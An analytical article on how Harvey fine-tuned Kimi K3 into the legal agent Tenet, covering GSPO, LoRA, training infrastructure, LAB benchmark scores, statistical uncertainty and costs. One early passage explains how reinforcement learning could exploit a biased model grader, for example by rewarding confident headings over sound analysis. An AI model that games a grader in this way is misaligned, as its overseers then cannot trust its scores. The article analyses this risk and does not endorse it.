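With 50 criteria per rubric and 64 rollouts per training step, the grader must make about 3,200 judgments per step, or 480,000 over 150 steps. Lawyers could not grade that many, and using the largest closed models would be expensive. Harvey compared several candidates with heavier frontier models and chose "Kimi 2.6", evidently Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for its balance of quality and efficiency. Harvey did not publish how often K2.6 agreed with the frontier models or with lawyers.

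Moonshot announced K2.6 on 21 April 2026, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), so the grader was a generation older than the model it graded. Using an older grader is reasonable because the rubric already contains the answer, and checking whether a memo mentions the Pinnacle licence is much easier than finding the clause in a data room.

Even rare grading errors add up over a long rubric. If the grader wrongly failed 2% of criteria at random, a flawless memo graded on 50 criteria would earn the perfect-score bonus only 36% of the time. Consistent errors are worse, because reinforcement learning amplifies whatever raises the score. If K2.6 tended to accept a confident heading as proof that the analysis beneath it was sound, training would produce more memos with such headings. Mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover, such as misstating a clause, may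 also go unpenalized. K2.6 and K3 come from the same company, so they may also miss the same kinds of errors.

Harvey has the grader rescore a group when the results are nearly tied. This averages out random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias. Tests with other graders are a better check for that bias. Tenet also improved on Mercor's APEX Agents, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash grades, so its gains weren't limited to work graded by K2.6.

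### From eight scores to one update

Harvey used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) to turn scores into changes in the model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba introduced the method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), and it contributed to the Qwen3 models. "Policy" means the model being trained, and a "group" is a set of attempts at the same task, eight in Harvey's case.

GSPO first compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

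A = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose eight attempts at the Crestview memo earn these invented scores, which have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Attempt | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.20 | +2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −1 |

The trainer makes everything the agent wrote in attempt 1 more likely, and does the same for attempt 2 half as strongly. It makes attempts 6, 7 and 8 less likely, and the three average attempts have no effect. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useful search and a pointless one within attempt 1 get equal credit, and only comparison across many tasks separates them.

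Harvey writes that it normalized advantages by the group's variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. In this example, dividing by the variance of 0.01 would give advantages of +20, +10, 0 and −10. Harvey probably meant the standard deviation, which the standard method uses.

The division is also why near-ties need a second grading. If the eight scores had been 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 three times and 0.69 three times, the advantages would be the same as in the table. One wrong verdict on a 50-criterion rubric can move a score by 0.02, enough to raise one of the worst memos in that group from 0.69 to 0.71 and tie it for second place.

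GSPO's next step deals with a mismatch in time. The copy of the model that wrote the attempts is usually slightly older than the one the trainer is updating. GSPO measures how far the two have drifted apart on a given attempt with the ratio

s = (p_new ÷ p_old)^(1/n),

where p_new is the probability that the current model would write exactly this text, p_old is the same probability for the older copy, and n is the number of tokens. The exponent keeps the ratio manageable. If the current model finds each of 100,000 tokens just 0.1% more likely, the whole text becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely. Taking the 100,000th root brings that back to 1.001.

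The objective is the average, over the eight attempts, of

min(s × A, clip(s) × A),

where "clip" holds s within a narrow band around 1. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. With s at 1.0002, attempt 1 contributes 2.0004, and the trainer can still raise that figure by making the text more likely. With s at 1.001, the contribution stays at 2.0008 however much more likely the text becomes, so attempt 1 has no further influence on the update. Clipping stops the model from moving too far on the strength of one old attempt.

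An earlier method, GRPO, calculates a separate ratio for every token. Zheng and colleagues argue that each ratio rests on a single sample and so adds mostly noise, which builds up over long responses and can permanently wreck a model. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, GSPO learned faster than GRPO with the same amount of computing, even though clipping discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. *ACLArena* (2026), a paper on training agents in several stages, uses GSPO throughout, citing its greater stability on long tasks.

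Other researchers dispute why it works and how well it suits long tasks. In experiments for *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), training with and without the ratio as a weight gave nearly identical learning curves, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from clipping. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) raises two problems with treating a long rollout as a single unit. An out-of-range ratio discards the whole rollout, including the parts that had barely drifted. An acceptable average can also hide large local changes. For example, if 100 tokens out of 100,000 each became 20% more likely and the rest stayed the same, s would be only 1.00018, well inside the band that Zheng and colleagues used.

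Harvey made two changes to GSPO that address part of this. First, Harvey ignores individual tokens whose probability has risen too much, which catches local drift that the average hides. The second change is what Harvey calls double-sided clipping. Standard GSPO limits a good attempt only once it has become too likely, and a bad one only once it has become too unlikely, so a bad attempt that has become too likely can still have an outsized effect on the update. Harvey's version presumably limits both directions. Neither change recovers the learning lost when a rollout of several hundred thousand tokens falls outside the band.

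### Training a side-car instead of the whole model

Harvey left K3's original weights unchanged and trained an addition to them, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A grid of weights W in one of K3's experts has 3,584 by 3,072 entries, about 11 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

W + U × V,

where U and V are two thin grids whose shared side is the rank, 64 in Harvey's case. Together they have about 426,000 entries, or 3.9% of the original. The product U × V is as large as W, but it can change W in only 64 independent directions.

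Harvey adapted all of K3's attention, feed-forward and expert weights, and counts about 500,000 expert tensors (grids of numbers) in the addition. That figure follows from K3's architecture, which has 896 experts in each of 92 layers and three grids per expert. The addition has a U and a V for every grid, for a total of 494,592.

This makes the adapter unusually large. At 426,000 entries per pair, the expert part alone has about 105 billion trainable numbers, roughly as many as K3 uses to process one token. At two bytes each, they take up about 210 gigabytes. Fireworks tells customers that a LoRA adapter is "only megabytes", which is true of the small ones most of them train. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a separate K3 run in which an open-source software team used rank 32 and saved more space by sharing one of the two thin grids among all 896 experts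 in a layer.

Even so, LoRA saved Harvey a lot of memory. AdamW, the algorithm that applied the training updates, keeps two running averages for every number it trains. At four bytes each, these averages would take about 22 terabytes for all of K3, but less than 1 terabyte for the adapter's expert part.

Fireworks recommends LoRA for changing a model's behavior and style, and full training for a new language, a new field or many unrelated tasks at once. Harvey's legal work spans 24 practice areas, which arguably makes full training worth considering, but K3 already had a lot of legal knowledge. Harvey mainly wanted it to search files more thoroughly, cite them and complete its tasks. Fireworks can also host many LoRA adapters on a single copy of K3, which suits Harvey's plan to build different models for different law firms.

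### Keeping the chips busy

Some rollouts finish after 50 turns and others run past 1,000. If the trainer waited for the slowest rollout in every batch, most of the chips would sit idle. Harvey therefore used asynchronous training, in which rollouts and training run at the same time. A coordinating program keeps many agents running, and the trainer takes each group of eight rollouts once it is complete. After every update, Fireworks loads the new weights into the running servers, so the agents continue without a restart.

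An agent may therefore begin a memo with one version of the model and finish it with another. SemiAnalysis calls this "policy staleness" and says that training tolerates some of it, but that very old samples make the model learn worse. Harvey set a hard limit on staleness but did not publish it. A strict limit could disadvantage the longest assignments, because their rollouts have the most time to go out of date.

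Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* describes how the company divides work with customers. The customer writes the training loop and controls the data, the reward and the environment. Fireworks provides the trainer, the servers that run the agents, and the software that synchronizes the model weights between them. Harvey could therefore control the parts that contain its legal expertise without building its own training cluster.

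### Why the numbers have to match

The servers that generate rollouts and the trainer that learns from them run different software, optimized for different jobs. Given the same weights and text, they can calculate slightly different probabilities because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that kept three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, but it would get 101 if it added the two small numbers first. AI chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add can depend on how many other requests they are handling.

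In a mixture-of-experts model, when two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and this changes everything calculated afterward. The trainer then treats the resulting gap between two sets of probabilities as drift in the model, even though the model has learned nothing.

Fireworks AI demonstrated the damage by training the GLM-5.2 model on the same arithmetic task twice, once with its matching software and once without. Without the software, the KL divergence between the servers and the trainer, which measures how much their probabilities differ, was about 0.013. Clipping discarded around 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed from about 0.9 to below 0.2 near step 20. With the software, the divergence was zero, clipping discarded nothing and the reward stayed high. Fireworks sells the remedy and reported only this one comparison,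 so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

The LMSYS run on K3 went better. Its divergence was about 0.002, because its servers used K3's 4-bit weights while the trainer calculated in a more precise format. Training remained stable for 60 steps, and K3 improved from solving 13 of 30 competition mathematics problems to 23. But LMSYS used GRPO and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. With GSPO, a steady disagreement of 0.002 per token would by itself bring s to about 0.998 on a long rollout, far below the 0.9997 at which Zheng and colleagues began to clip. The trainer could avoid that by recalculating the old probabilities itself, which takes extra computing. Harvey and Fireworks tried to remove the disagreement at its source.

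Fireworks matched the low-level programs that do the arithmetic in training and inference, and fixed the order of addition so that other traffic on a server no longer affects the result. Harvey passed the agent's output to the trainer as the original tokens, a practice called token-in, token-out. Given plain text, the trainer might have split a word into different tokens and scored a sequence that the model never produced. LMSYS (2026) describes a server that keeps the exact tokens for this purpose.

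Harvey also used router replay, in which the servers record which experts processed each token and the trainer reuses those choices. K3 routes each token to 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which makes 1,472 choices per token and about 147 million for a rollout of 100,000 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues present not needing this kind of replay as one of GSPO's main advantages, but Harvey needed both because it was solving a different problem. In Zheng and colleagues' Qwen model, about 10% of the experts that handled a given text changed after each update, because the model had changed. Replay kept those changes from disrupting GRPO's token-level ratios, and GSPO made replay unnecessary. Harvey used replay to correct disagreements between two pieces of software running the same weights. Zheng and colleagues expected GSPO to tolerate such disagreements too, but they did not test it on rollouts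 as long as Harvey's.

Fireworks advertises exactly zero divergence for GLM-5.2. For Tenet, Harvey says only that it minimized the numerical gaps, and neither company has published a figure.

### Hardware, time and a count that does not quite add up

Harvey reports that each training step used eight groups of eight rollouts, and that each epoch consisted of 150 steps and more than 10,000 rollouts. But 150 steps of 64 rollouts add up to only 9,600. An epoch is also normally one pass through all the training tasks, and 150 steps with eight tasks each would cover only 1,200 of the roughly 1,750.

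Discarded rollouts would explain both gaps. Eight attempts at each of the 1,750 tasks would make 14,000 rollouts. If the trainer took 9,600, it would have used 69% of them. The rest may have been too stale, failed for technical reasons, or belonged to groups whose scores were all the same. Harvey does not say whether it discarded any rollouts. Fireworks gives a higher figure of "tens of thousands" of rollouts per checkpoint (a saved version of the model). That would fit if Harvey trained for two or more epochs.

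The training ran on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or around 220,000 chip-hours if all of them ran the whole time. If they averaged 30% of peak speed, that comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimated EU threshold for counting as a new model.

Two months is longer than one epoch should have taken. The LMSYS run took 12 minutes per step on 64 similar chips, also with 64 rollouts per step. Harvey's 150 steps would take about two weeks if that time is scaled roughly to rollouts of 100,000 tokens and 150 chips. The rest of the time could have gone to further epochs, trial runs or the reading that agents do between turns, which this estimate leaves out.

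The two months also start too early, around 20 June if counted back from 20 August. That is almost four weeks before Moonshot launched K3 and more than five weeks before it released the weights. Harvey may have had early access through Fireworks. Moonshot gave some partners the weights in advance, since LMSYS published the results of its 12-hour run on release day. Harvey may also have counted preparatory training on an older model, such as Kimi K2.6.

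## How well the trained model does legal work

On LAB, Harvey's test of long legal assignments, Tenet completed 19.7% of the tasks that Harvey had kept out of training, compared with 10.8% for unmodified Kimi K3. Tenet made at least one error or omission on about four in five tasks. Harvey's training very likely made K3 better at this kind of work, though probably by less than the published comparisons suggest, because some of the tests are small and some of the gain comes from the software around the model.

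### How LAB scores a piece of work

LAB's first 1,250 public tasks have about 75,000 criteria in total. Harvey shares the private hold-out set only with selected testers, so that nobody else can train on it. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, the hold-out set contains 120 tasks, five for each of LAB's 24 practice areas. LAB Contracts, the set of in-house contracting tasks, has its own hold-out set of 50 tasks.

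Language models grade the work. In Vals AI's version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each check the finished documents against every criterion. A judge counts a task as complete only if the documents meet all the criteria, and the model's score is the average of the two judges' completion rates. If one judge passes a memo on every criterion and the other fails it on one, the memo counts as half a completed task.

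Grupen and colleagues call this all-pass grading and justify it by how partners review work. They argue that a report identifying eight of a deal's ten risks is "materially incomplete" because either of the missing two could change the price or emerge after closing. That reasoning fits a missed contract better than some of the smaller criteria. Rubrics also cover formatting, so a memo with one formatting fault scores zero, the same as a memo that omits the most dangerous clause in the data room. A lawyer who was going to check the draft anyway would find the first memo far more useful.

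Because LAB is strict, its scores are much lower than those on older legal tests. When Harvey added GPT-5.6 Sol to its product in July, it reported that the model scored 92.7% on the older BigLaw Bench and 2.5% on LAB (Harvey, 2026).

### Why 95% right is usually a fail

If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion in an average rubric of 50, and the chances are independent, it meets all 50 with probability

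0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. At 90% per criterion the figure falls to 0.5%, and at 99% it rises to 61%. Small improvements near the top of the scale therefore produce large jumps in the all-pass rate. In this simple model, K3's 10.8% corresponds to meeting 95.6% of criteria and Tenet's 19.7% to meeting 96.8%. The average number of missed criteria per task drops from 2.2 to 1.6. "Almost twice as many tasks completed" and "about a quarter fewer mistakes" could thus describe the same improvement.

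Real failures are correlated, however. In the Crestview assignment, the 57 criteria belong to nine legal issues, and an agent that never opens one of the contracts can fail every criterion for an issue at once. Suppose the agent got each issue either entirely right or entirely wrong, with an independent 95% chance of getting it right. It would produce a perfect memo 63% of the time, compared with 5% if it had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of the 57 criteria.

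Actual results lie between these extremes. Vals AI found that K3 met 93.5% of criteria and completed 12.9% of tasks. If each task had 50 independent criteria, K3 would have completed only 3.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and completed 27.1% of tasks, compared with 15% under the same assumption. Clustering accounts for some of the difference between the actual and calculated rates. The rest comes from differences between tasks, since a short rubric on an easy matter is much easier to satisfy in full than one with hundreds of criteria.

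Harvey's earlier work with Applied Compute on the GLM-5.1 model shows what the failures have in common. Before training, GLM-5.1 failed roughly 1,500 of about 10,000 criteria across 180 test tasks. Harvey traced many of these failures to three habits:

- The model sometimes produced no usable file, which can fail a whole rubric at once. Learning to deliver one every time turned 185 criteria from fail to pass.
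- It rounded numbers in the middle of calculations, for example from 1.9 to 2, so that later totals came out wrong. More exact work gained 243 criteria.
- It invented contents for the source documents or brought in findings from elsewhere. Better grounding gained 70.

In one merger assignment, the untrained model's script for building a Word document crashed, and the model met only 6% of the criteria. The trained version used the document tool already in its workspace and met 80%.

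In Vals AI's results by practice area, averaged across all models, agents met the largest share of criteria in corporate mergers and acquisitions (94.9%) but completed the largest share of tasks in energy and natural resources (30.6%). Clustering also helps explain this mismatch, but each area has only five tasks, so one unusually easy task can produce it too.

### Tenet compared with K3

The table gives the results that Fireworks AI and Harvey published for the two models. LAB and LAB Contracts use all-pass scoring, so their percentages are much lower than the others.

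| Test | What the model does | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB hold-out set | Completes assignments from a client's files | 10.8% | 19.7% | +8.9 |
| LAB Contracts hold-out set | Drafts, reviews and negotiates contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% | +2.0 |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Does a lawyer's tasks in a simulated workplace | 58.8% | 74.0% | +15.2 |
| Redline Bench | Marks up a contract over several rounds of negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% | +6.2 |
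| PRBench, hard subset | Answers difficult questions in law and finance | 36.0% | 36.8% | +0.8 |
| LegalBench, CUAD, MAUD, APEX v1 | Applies legal knowledge to shorter questions | – | – | No significant fall |

Harvey compared both models with closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tenet came first on LAB Contracts and second on LAB. Much of that result is due to K3, which was already competitive before Harvey trained it. In August, K3 scored 14.9% on Mercor's leaderboard for LAB's public tasks, behind Claude Opus 5 (17.8%), slightly ahead of Fable 5 (14.4%), and far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (2.7%).

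The flat results come from tests of what a model knows or can work out from a short passage. LegalBench covers six kinds of legal reasoning in 162 small tasks. In CUAD, a model finds 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts, and in MAUD, it answers questions about the terms of 152 merger agreements. Harvey had rewarded Tenet for searching files and drafting documents, so there was little reason to expect a gain on these tests. The worry was that heavy training on one kind of work would damage the model's general knowledge of law.

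These tests offer reasonable evidence that no serious damage occurred, but they had little room to show improvement. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, dated 1 October 2026, lists the top three models at 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. Models as different as Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon score within 0.3 points of each other, so LegalBench is no longer much help in judging which is the better legal model.

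Harvey also adapted some of the older tests. LegalBench's grader requires an exact match, so a model that answers "the mark is fanciful" instead of "fanciful" is marked wrong. Harvey forced Tenet's answers into a fixed format to avoid this. The standard measure for CUAD and MAUD requires the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which most makers of closed models do not reveal, so Harvey used simpler measures. These changes are sensible, but they make Tenet's scores hard to compare with older published ones.

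### How much of the gain could be luck

A score on 120 tasks depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the set. If the two LAB results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically move by chance, is

√(0.197 × 0.803 ÷ 120 + 0.108 × 0.892 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.046.

The 8.9-point gain is therefore about 1.9 standard errors. If training had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. The 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from roughly zero to 18 points.

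This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and comparing the models task by task removes much of that shared variation. Tenet completed about 24 tasks and K3 completed 13. If nine of those tasks were the same, Tenet completed 15 that K3 did not, and K3 completed four that Tenet did not. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Harvey has not published the task-level results needed to check the actual overlap.

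The decimals suggest that Harvey averaged several runs. On 50 contract tasks, Tenet's 11.3% would be 5.65 tasks and K3's 9.3% would be 4.65. A single run can't produce those numbers, even if two judges disagree. Three runs would fit, with 17 successes in 150 attempts for Tenet and 14 for K3. Tenet's 19.7% on LAB also fits three runs. Repeating the test averages out random variation between an agent's runs, but the same 120 tasks may still happen to suit one model.

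Two other training runs add evidence that legal training helps. In June, Fireworks AI raised Kimi K2.6 from 11 to 15 completed tasks out of 100, a gain of less than one standard error and weak evidence on its own. Applied Compute raised GLM-5.1 from 5.9% to 12.6% on 180 tasks, a gain of about 2.2 standard errors. Counting Kimi K3, three different base models improved after legal training, and chance is much less likely to explain all three gains than any single one.

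The contracts result is very weak evidence of improvement. The two-point gain is one more task out of 50, and the standard error is about six points. Harvey correctly describes the gain as 20% more tasks, but it would need roughly 1,850 hold-out tasks for a two-point difference to reach two standard errors. First place on LAB Contracts is equally uncertain if the next model was only a task or two behind. LAB's 1,749 public tasks would be almost enough for such a comparison, but Tenet has probably trained on them.

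### How much comes from the harness

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its weights. Harvey ran Tenet on LAB in the standard public harness with one addition, a "finish" tool that the agent calls when its work is done. Harvey had introduced the tool for training and kept it for the test. K3's 10.8% came from Vals AI, which at that point ran the test without the tool, so a run could have ended early when the agent had only paused to describe its next step.

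A later Vals AI result suggests that the tool mattered little. In the autumn, Vals AI gave the finish tool to every model, made several other improvements to the harness, corrected faults in the test and reran everything. K3's score rose from 10.8% to 12.9%. All those changes together added about two points, so the tool alone is unlikely to explain much of Tenet's nine-point lead. Tenet's lead over K3's newer score is 6.8 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, but this comparison disadvantages Tenet because its August score did not benefit from the corrections.

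The harness made a much bigger difference on APEX Agents, Mercor's test of long professional tasks. Mercor gives a model access to files through a fixed set of structured tools, while Harvey gave Tenet a command line and let it work on the files directly. When Harvey ran unmodified K3 in its own setup, K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. So of the 15.2-point gain in the table, 8.7 points came from the harness and 6.5 from training.

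Harvey disclosed this in its appendix but kept Mercor's published scores as the main comparison for the other models. Its reason was that the new harness had mixed effects, raising Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. Comparing Tenet in its best harness with other models in theirs is fair for a customer choosing between complete products, but the 67.5% figure is a better measure of what Harvey's training did.

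Redline Bench gives a cleaner result because Harvey did not design the test setup or train Tenet in it. Crosby, a law firm built around AI, wrote the test, and Harvey used Crosby's default harness, scripts and judges. Tenet scored 6.2 points higher than K3, close to its 6.5-point gain on APEX Agents when both models use the same harness.

### Harvey's own test and other people's

Some of the LAB gain could come from familiarity with how Harvey writes tasks and rubrics, since Tenet trained on tasks of the same design. A law firm would benefit little from that part, because its partners don't write rubrics.

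The gains on APEX Agents and Redline Bench are the best answer to this objection, since neither test appeared in Tenet's training. Mercor says it developed APEX Agents with Harvey and the file-storage company Box, and Mercor's experts also helped make Tenet's training data. Redline Bench is more independent of Harvey, although its contract negotiations resemble those in LAB's contracting tasks, on which Harvey probably trained Tenet.

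Mercor independently tested Tenet on APEX v1, the predecessor of APEX Agents, which has a section based on the work of an associate at a large law firm. With access provided by Harvey, Mercor ran and graded 100 private tasks without showing Harvey the tasks, the runs or the individual scores. Tenet did about as well as K3. This is good evidence that Harvey's training left K3's legal knowledge intact, although a test of 100 tasks could easily miss a drop of a few points. The result does not confirm the gains in agentic work, where all of Tenet's scores come from Harvey's own runs.

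### Why Artificial Analysis gets different numbers

Artificial Analysis also runs 120 private LAB tasks, using its own setup, and gets very different scores. It put unmodified K3 at 26.7%, according to Moonshot's Kimi site. That is two and a half times the figure Harvey used for K3, and higher than the 19.7% that Tenet, the specially trained version, scored in a different setup.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains how its original version differed from Harvey's:

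- It used its own harness, which summarises earlier work when an agent runs out of room. Harvey's standard harness failed the run at that point.
- It left out Harvey's scripts for producing Word and PowerPoint files and let models write their own code for this.
- It required the exact filename given in the task, while Harvey accepted near matches.
- It used one judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal under all-pass scoring. In Harvey's work with Applied Compute, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on just over 95% of criteria, which leaves up to two or three disputed criteria per task on an average rubric. Even the best judges changed their verdict on up to 1.1% of criteria when they graded the same work again. Vals AI also found that the standard setup lost tracked changes when it read Word files, so judges could not see which text an agent had inserted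 or deleted in a contract. Vals AI fixed this, and Harvey adopted the fix.

A lenient judge would have raised the other models' scores too, so leniency can't fully explain K3's score. The table compares Artificial Analysis's original results with Mercor's August results, which cover the public tasks.

| Model | Mercor | Artificial Analysis, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 14.9% | 26.7% |
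| Claude Fable 5 | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.6% | 5.0% |

Fable 5 scored about the same in both evaluations, and the other two Claude models did worse with Artificial Analysis, so K3 seems to have been unusually well suited to Artificial Analysis's simple harness. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, was not well suited to it, completing none of the tasks for Artificial Analysis but 11 of 100 for Fireworks. The strict filename rule could explain this if K2.6 often named its files wrongly, but Artificial Analysis does not say whether it did.

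A better harness might have gained Harvey as many points as two months of training did. It might also have raised Tenet's score, but the training could have taught K3 habits that it already showed in Artificial Analysis's setup. Nobody has published a Tenet score from that setup, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up.

### Invented facts

A memo can meet every criterion in a rubric and still include an obligation that appears in none of the contracts. To address this, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a revised version developed with Harvey, checks each document for hallucinations, meaning claims that the client's files do not support. A task with a material hallucination scores zero. Artificial Analysis says Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a main factor in which drafts lawyers preferred.

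The check changed the ranking considerably. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led with 20.8%. It met fewer criteria, 94.4%, but produced about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. OpenAI's general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came second with 15.0%. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) describes the first version of Astra for Law, which OpenAI released in September, as a legal edition of its GPT-6 Astra model. The current version has its own index for legal search.

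Harvey has not published a hallucination rate for Tenet. The reward it describes has no explicit penalty for hallucination, but this did not necessarily make Tenet hallucinate more. GLM-5.1 hallucinated less after training, even though Applied Compute had not directly penalised hallucination. Tenet's 19.7% is not directly comparable with Astra for Law's 20.8%, because some of the tasks Tenet completed might have scored zero under the newer scoring rules.

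### General models since August

LAB scores have risen quickly. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reported in May that the leading models each completed less than 10% of tasks. In the Vals AI standings below, dated 30 October, four models had passed 20%. Tenet is not among the 33 models listed.

| Rank | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% |
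| 2 | Muse Spark Open | 25.00% |
| 3 | Wonder | 23.75% |
| 4 | Wonder Full | 23.33% |
| 5 | Grok 4.7 | 18.33% |
| 15 | Kimi K3 | 12.92% |
| 17 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11.67% |
| 21 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.17% |
| 24 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% |

Four of these models have scores above Tenet's 19.7%, but they were tested on a corrected version. Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Under all-pass scoring, one impossible criterion makes a task impossible to pass. If each of the 17 had been in a different task, even a perfect agent could have scored only 86% on the older version. Vals AI also made the harness more forgiving. The harness now summarises long sessions instead of failing them, prompts an agent that stops without declaring its work finished, and limits how much text one tool call can return. Vals AI says scores from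 the two versions are not comparable.

As a rough conversion, if the changes had raised Tenet's score in the same proportion as K3's, Tenet would have scored about 23.5%, close to the two Wonder models. Each of these scores has a standard error of around four points, so the top four models and Tenet, at its estimated score, could be in almost any order. Tenet has probably lost second place, but it may not be far behind the general models.

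The same table contains evidence for specialised training, because general progress apparently does not raise LAB scores automatically. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the result of Moonshot's own broad further training of K3, completed one and a half fewer LAB tasks than K3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which score near the top of general rankings, completed even fewer. Harvey trained K3 much more narrowly and reported a gain of nearly nine points.

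Some of the "general" models may also have had legal training. Harvey published LAB partly so that AI companies would train on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey's co-founder said that it is hard to know whether a dataset is good until many people have trained on it, and that AI companies increasingly report LAB scores for their new models. Developers who want a good score have a reason to train on the public tasks, as Harvey did. The highest score on Mercor's board of public tasks, 27.4%, is almost the same as Gemini 4 Argon's on the private set, so the leading models have probably not just memorised answers. But training on the 1,749 public tasks could also improve a model's performance on the private ones, which have the same design, and the developers have not said how much they trained on them.

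## What specialised training costs and what it buys

An average LAB task costs $5.92 in model use with Tenet and $5.62 with unmodified K3, according to Fireworks AI. Tenet completes 19.7% of tasks and K3 10.8%, so each completed task costs about $30 with Tenet (5.92 ÷ 0.197) and $52 with K3 (5.62 ÷ 0.108). Over 100 tasks, Harvey would pay $30 more for Tenet and get about nine more tasks completed flawlessly. The costs per completed task are rough because the pass rates come from only 120 tasks. Moving the pass rates one standard error in either direction gives a range of $25 to $37 for Tenet and $41 to $70 for K3.

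### From the price of a token to the price of a finished task

Suppliers advertise prices per token, which are a poor guide to what an agent's work costs. In the newer version of the test that Vals AI runs, K3 used 7.48 million tokens and cost $4.14 per task. That averages about 55 cents per million tokens, far below K3's list prices of $3 for input and $15 for output. Most of the tokens were probably repeated input, for which suppliers charge only $0.30 per million. If 100,000 of the tokens were output, the $4.14 might consist of $1.50 for output, $2.17 for about 7.2 million tokens of repeated input and $0.47 for about 160,000 tokens of new input.

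Kimi K3.1 Pro's token prices are a third lower than K3's, but it used 32 million tokens per task, more than four times as many as K3. A task therefore cost $9.00. K3.1 Pro also completed slightly fewer tasks, so each completed task cost $77, compared with $32 for K3.

Harvey says Tenet improved performance while keeping cost stable. Training rewarded the model for saving tokens, which probably kept its more thorough work from becoming much more expensive.

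Revising the test cut K3's cost per completed task from $52 to $32 without any training. Tenet's $30 comes from the older version, so its real cost advantage over K3 may be smaller than the August figures suggest.

### What the $30 leaves out

Dividing cost by the pass rate assumes that a failed attempt is a small expense and that the model will eventually succeed. In real work, some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries. A new client matter also has no rubric, so if one memo in five is perfect, a lawyer has to check them all to find it.

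Suppose that check takes an hour and costs $300, an invented but modest figure. The cost per completed task becomes

(model cost + review cost) ÷ pass rate,

or about $1,550 for Tenet and $2,830 for K3. If Tenet were free to run, its figure would fall by only $30. Nearly all of its advantage in this calculation comes from making fewer mistakes.

Lawyers would fix a memo with one error, though, rather than throw it away. If the criteria are independent, Tenet misses roughly 1.6 per task and K3 misses roughly 2.2. If finding and fixing each miss takes ten minutes of the same lawyer's time, Tenet saves $30 of work per task, about five times what it costs to run. Neither calculation includes errors that reach the client, which could cost far more.

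### Cheap and expensive general models

Prices differ much more among general models than between Tenet and K3. The first four columns below are Vals AI's results as of 19 November, and the last is cost divided by pass rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% | 6.9 million | $10.55 | $39 |
| Muse Ember | 25.00% | 9.7 million | $0.12 | $0.48 |
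| Muse Spark Open | 25.00% | 22.3 million | $13.63 | $55 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 21.67% | 31.9 million | $1.23 | $5.68 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 15.83% | 4.0 million | $0.73 | $4.61 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.92% | 7.5 million | $4.14 | $32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.17% | 31.6 million | $21.81 | $238 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 11.0 million | $25.46 | $360 |

Tenet compares poorly with Muse Ember on cost. Muse Ember completed a quarter of the tasks for 12 cents each, or just over one cent per million tokens. That is below the lowest ordinary input price on Fireworks AI's price list, so the figure may reflect heavy reuse of stored text or an introductory price. But even at 20 times that price, Muse Ember would cost less than half as much per task as Tenet.

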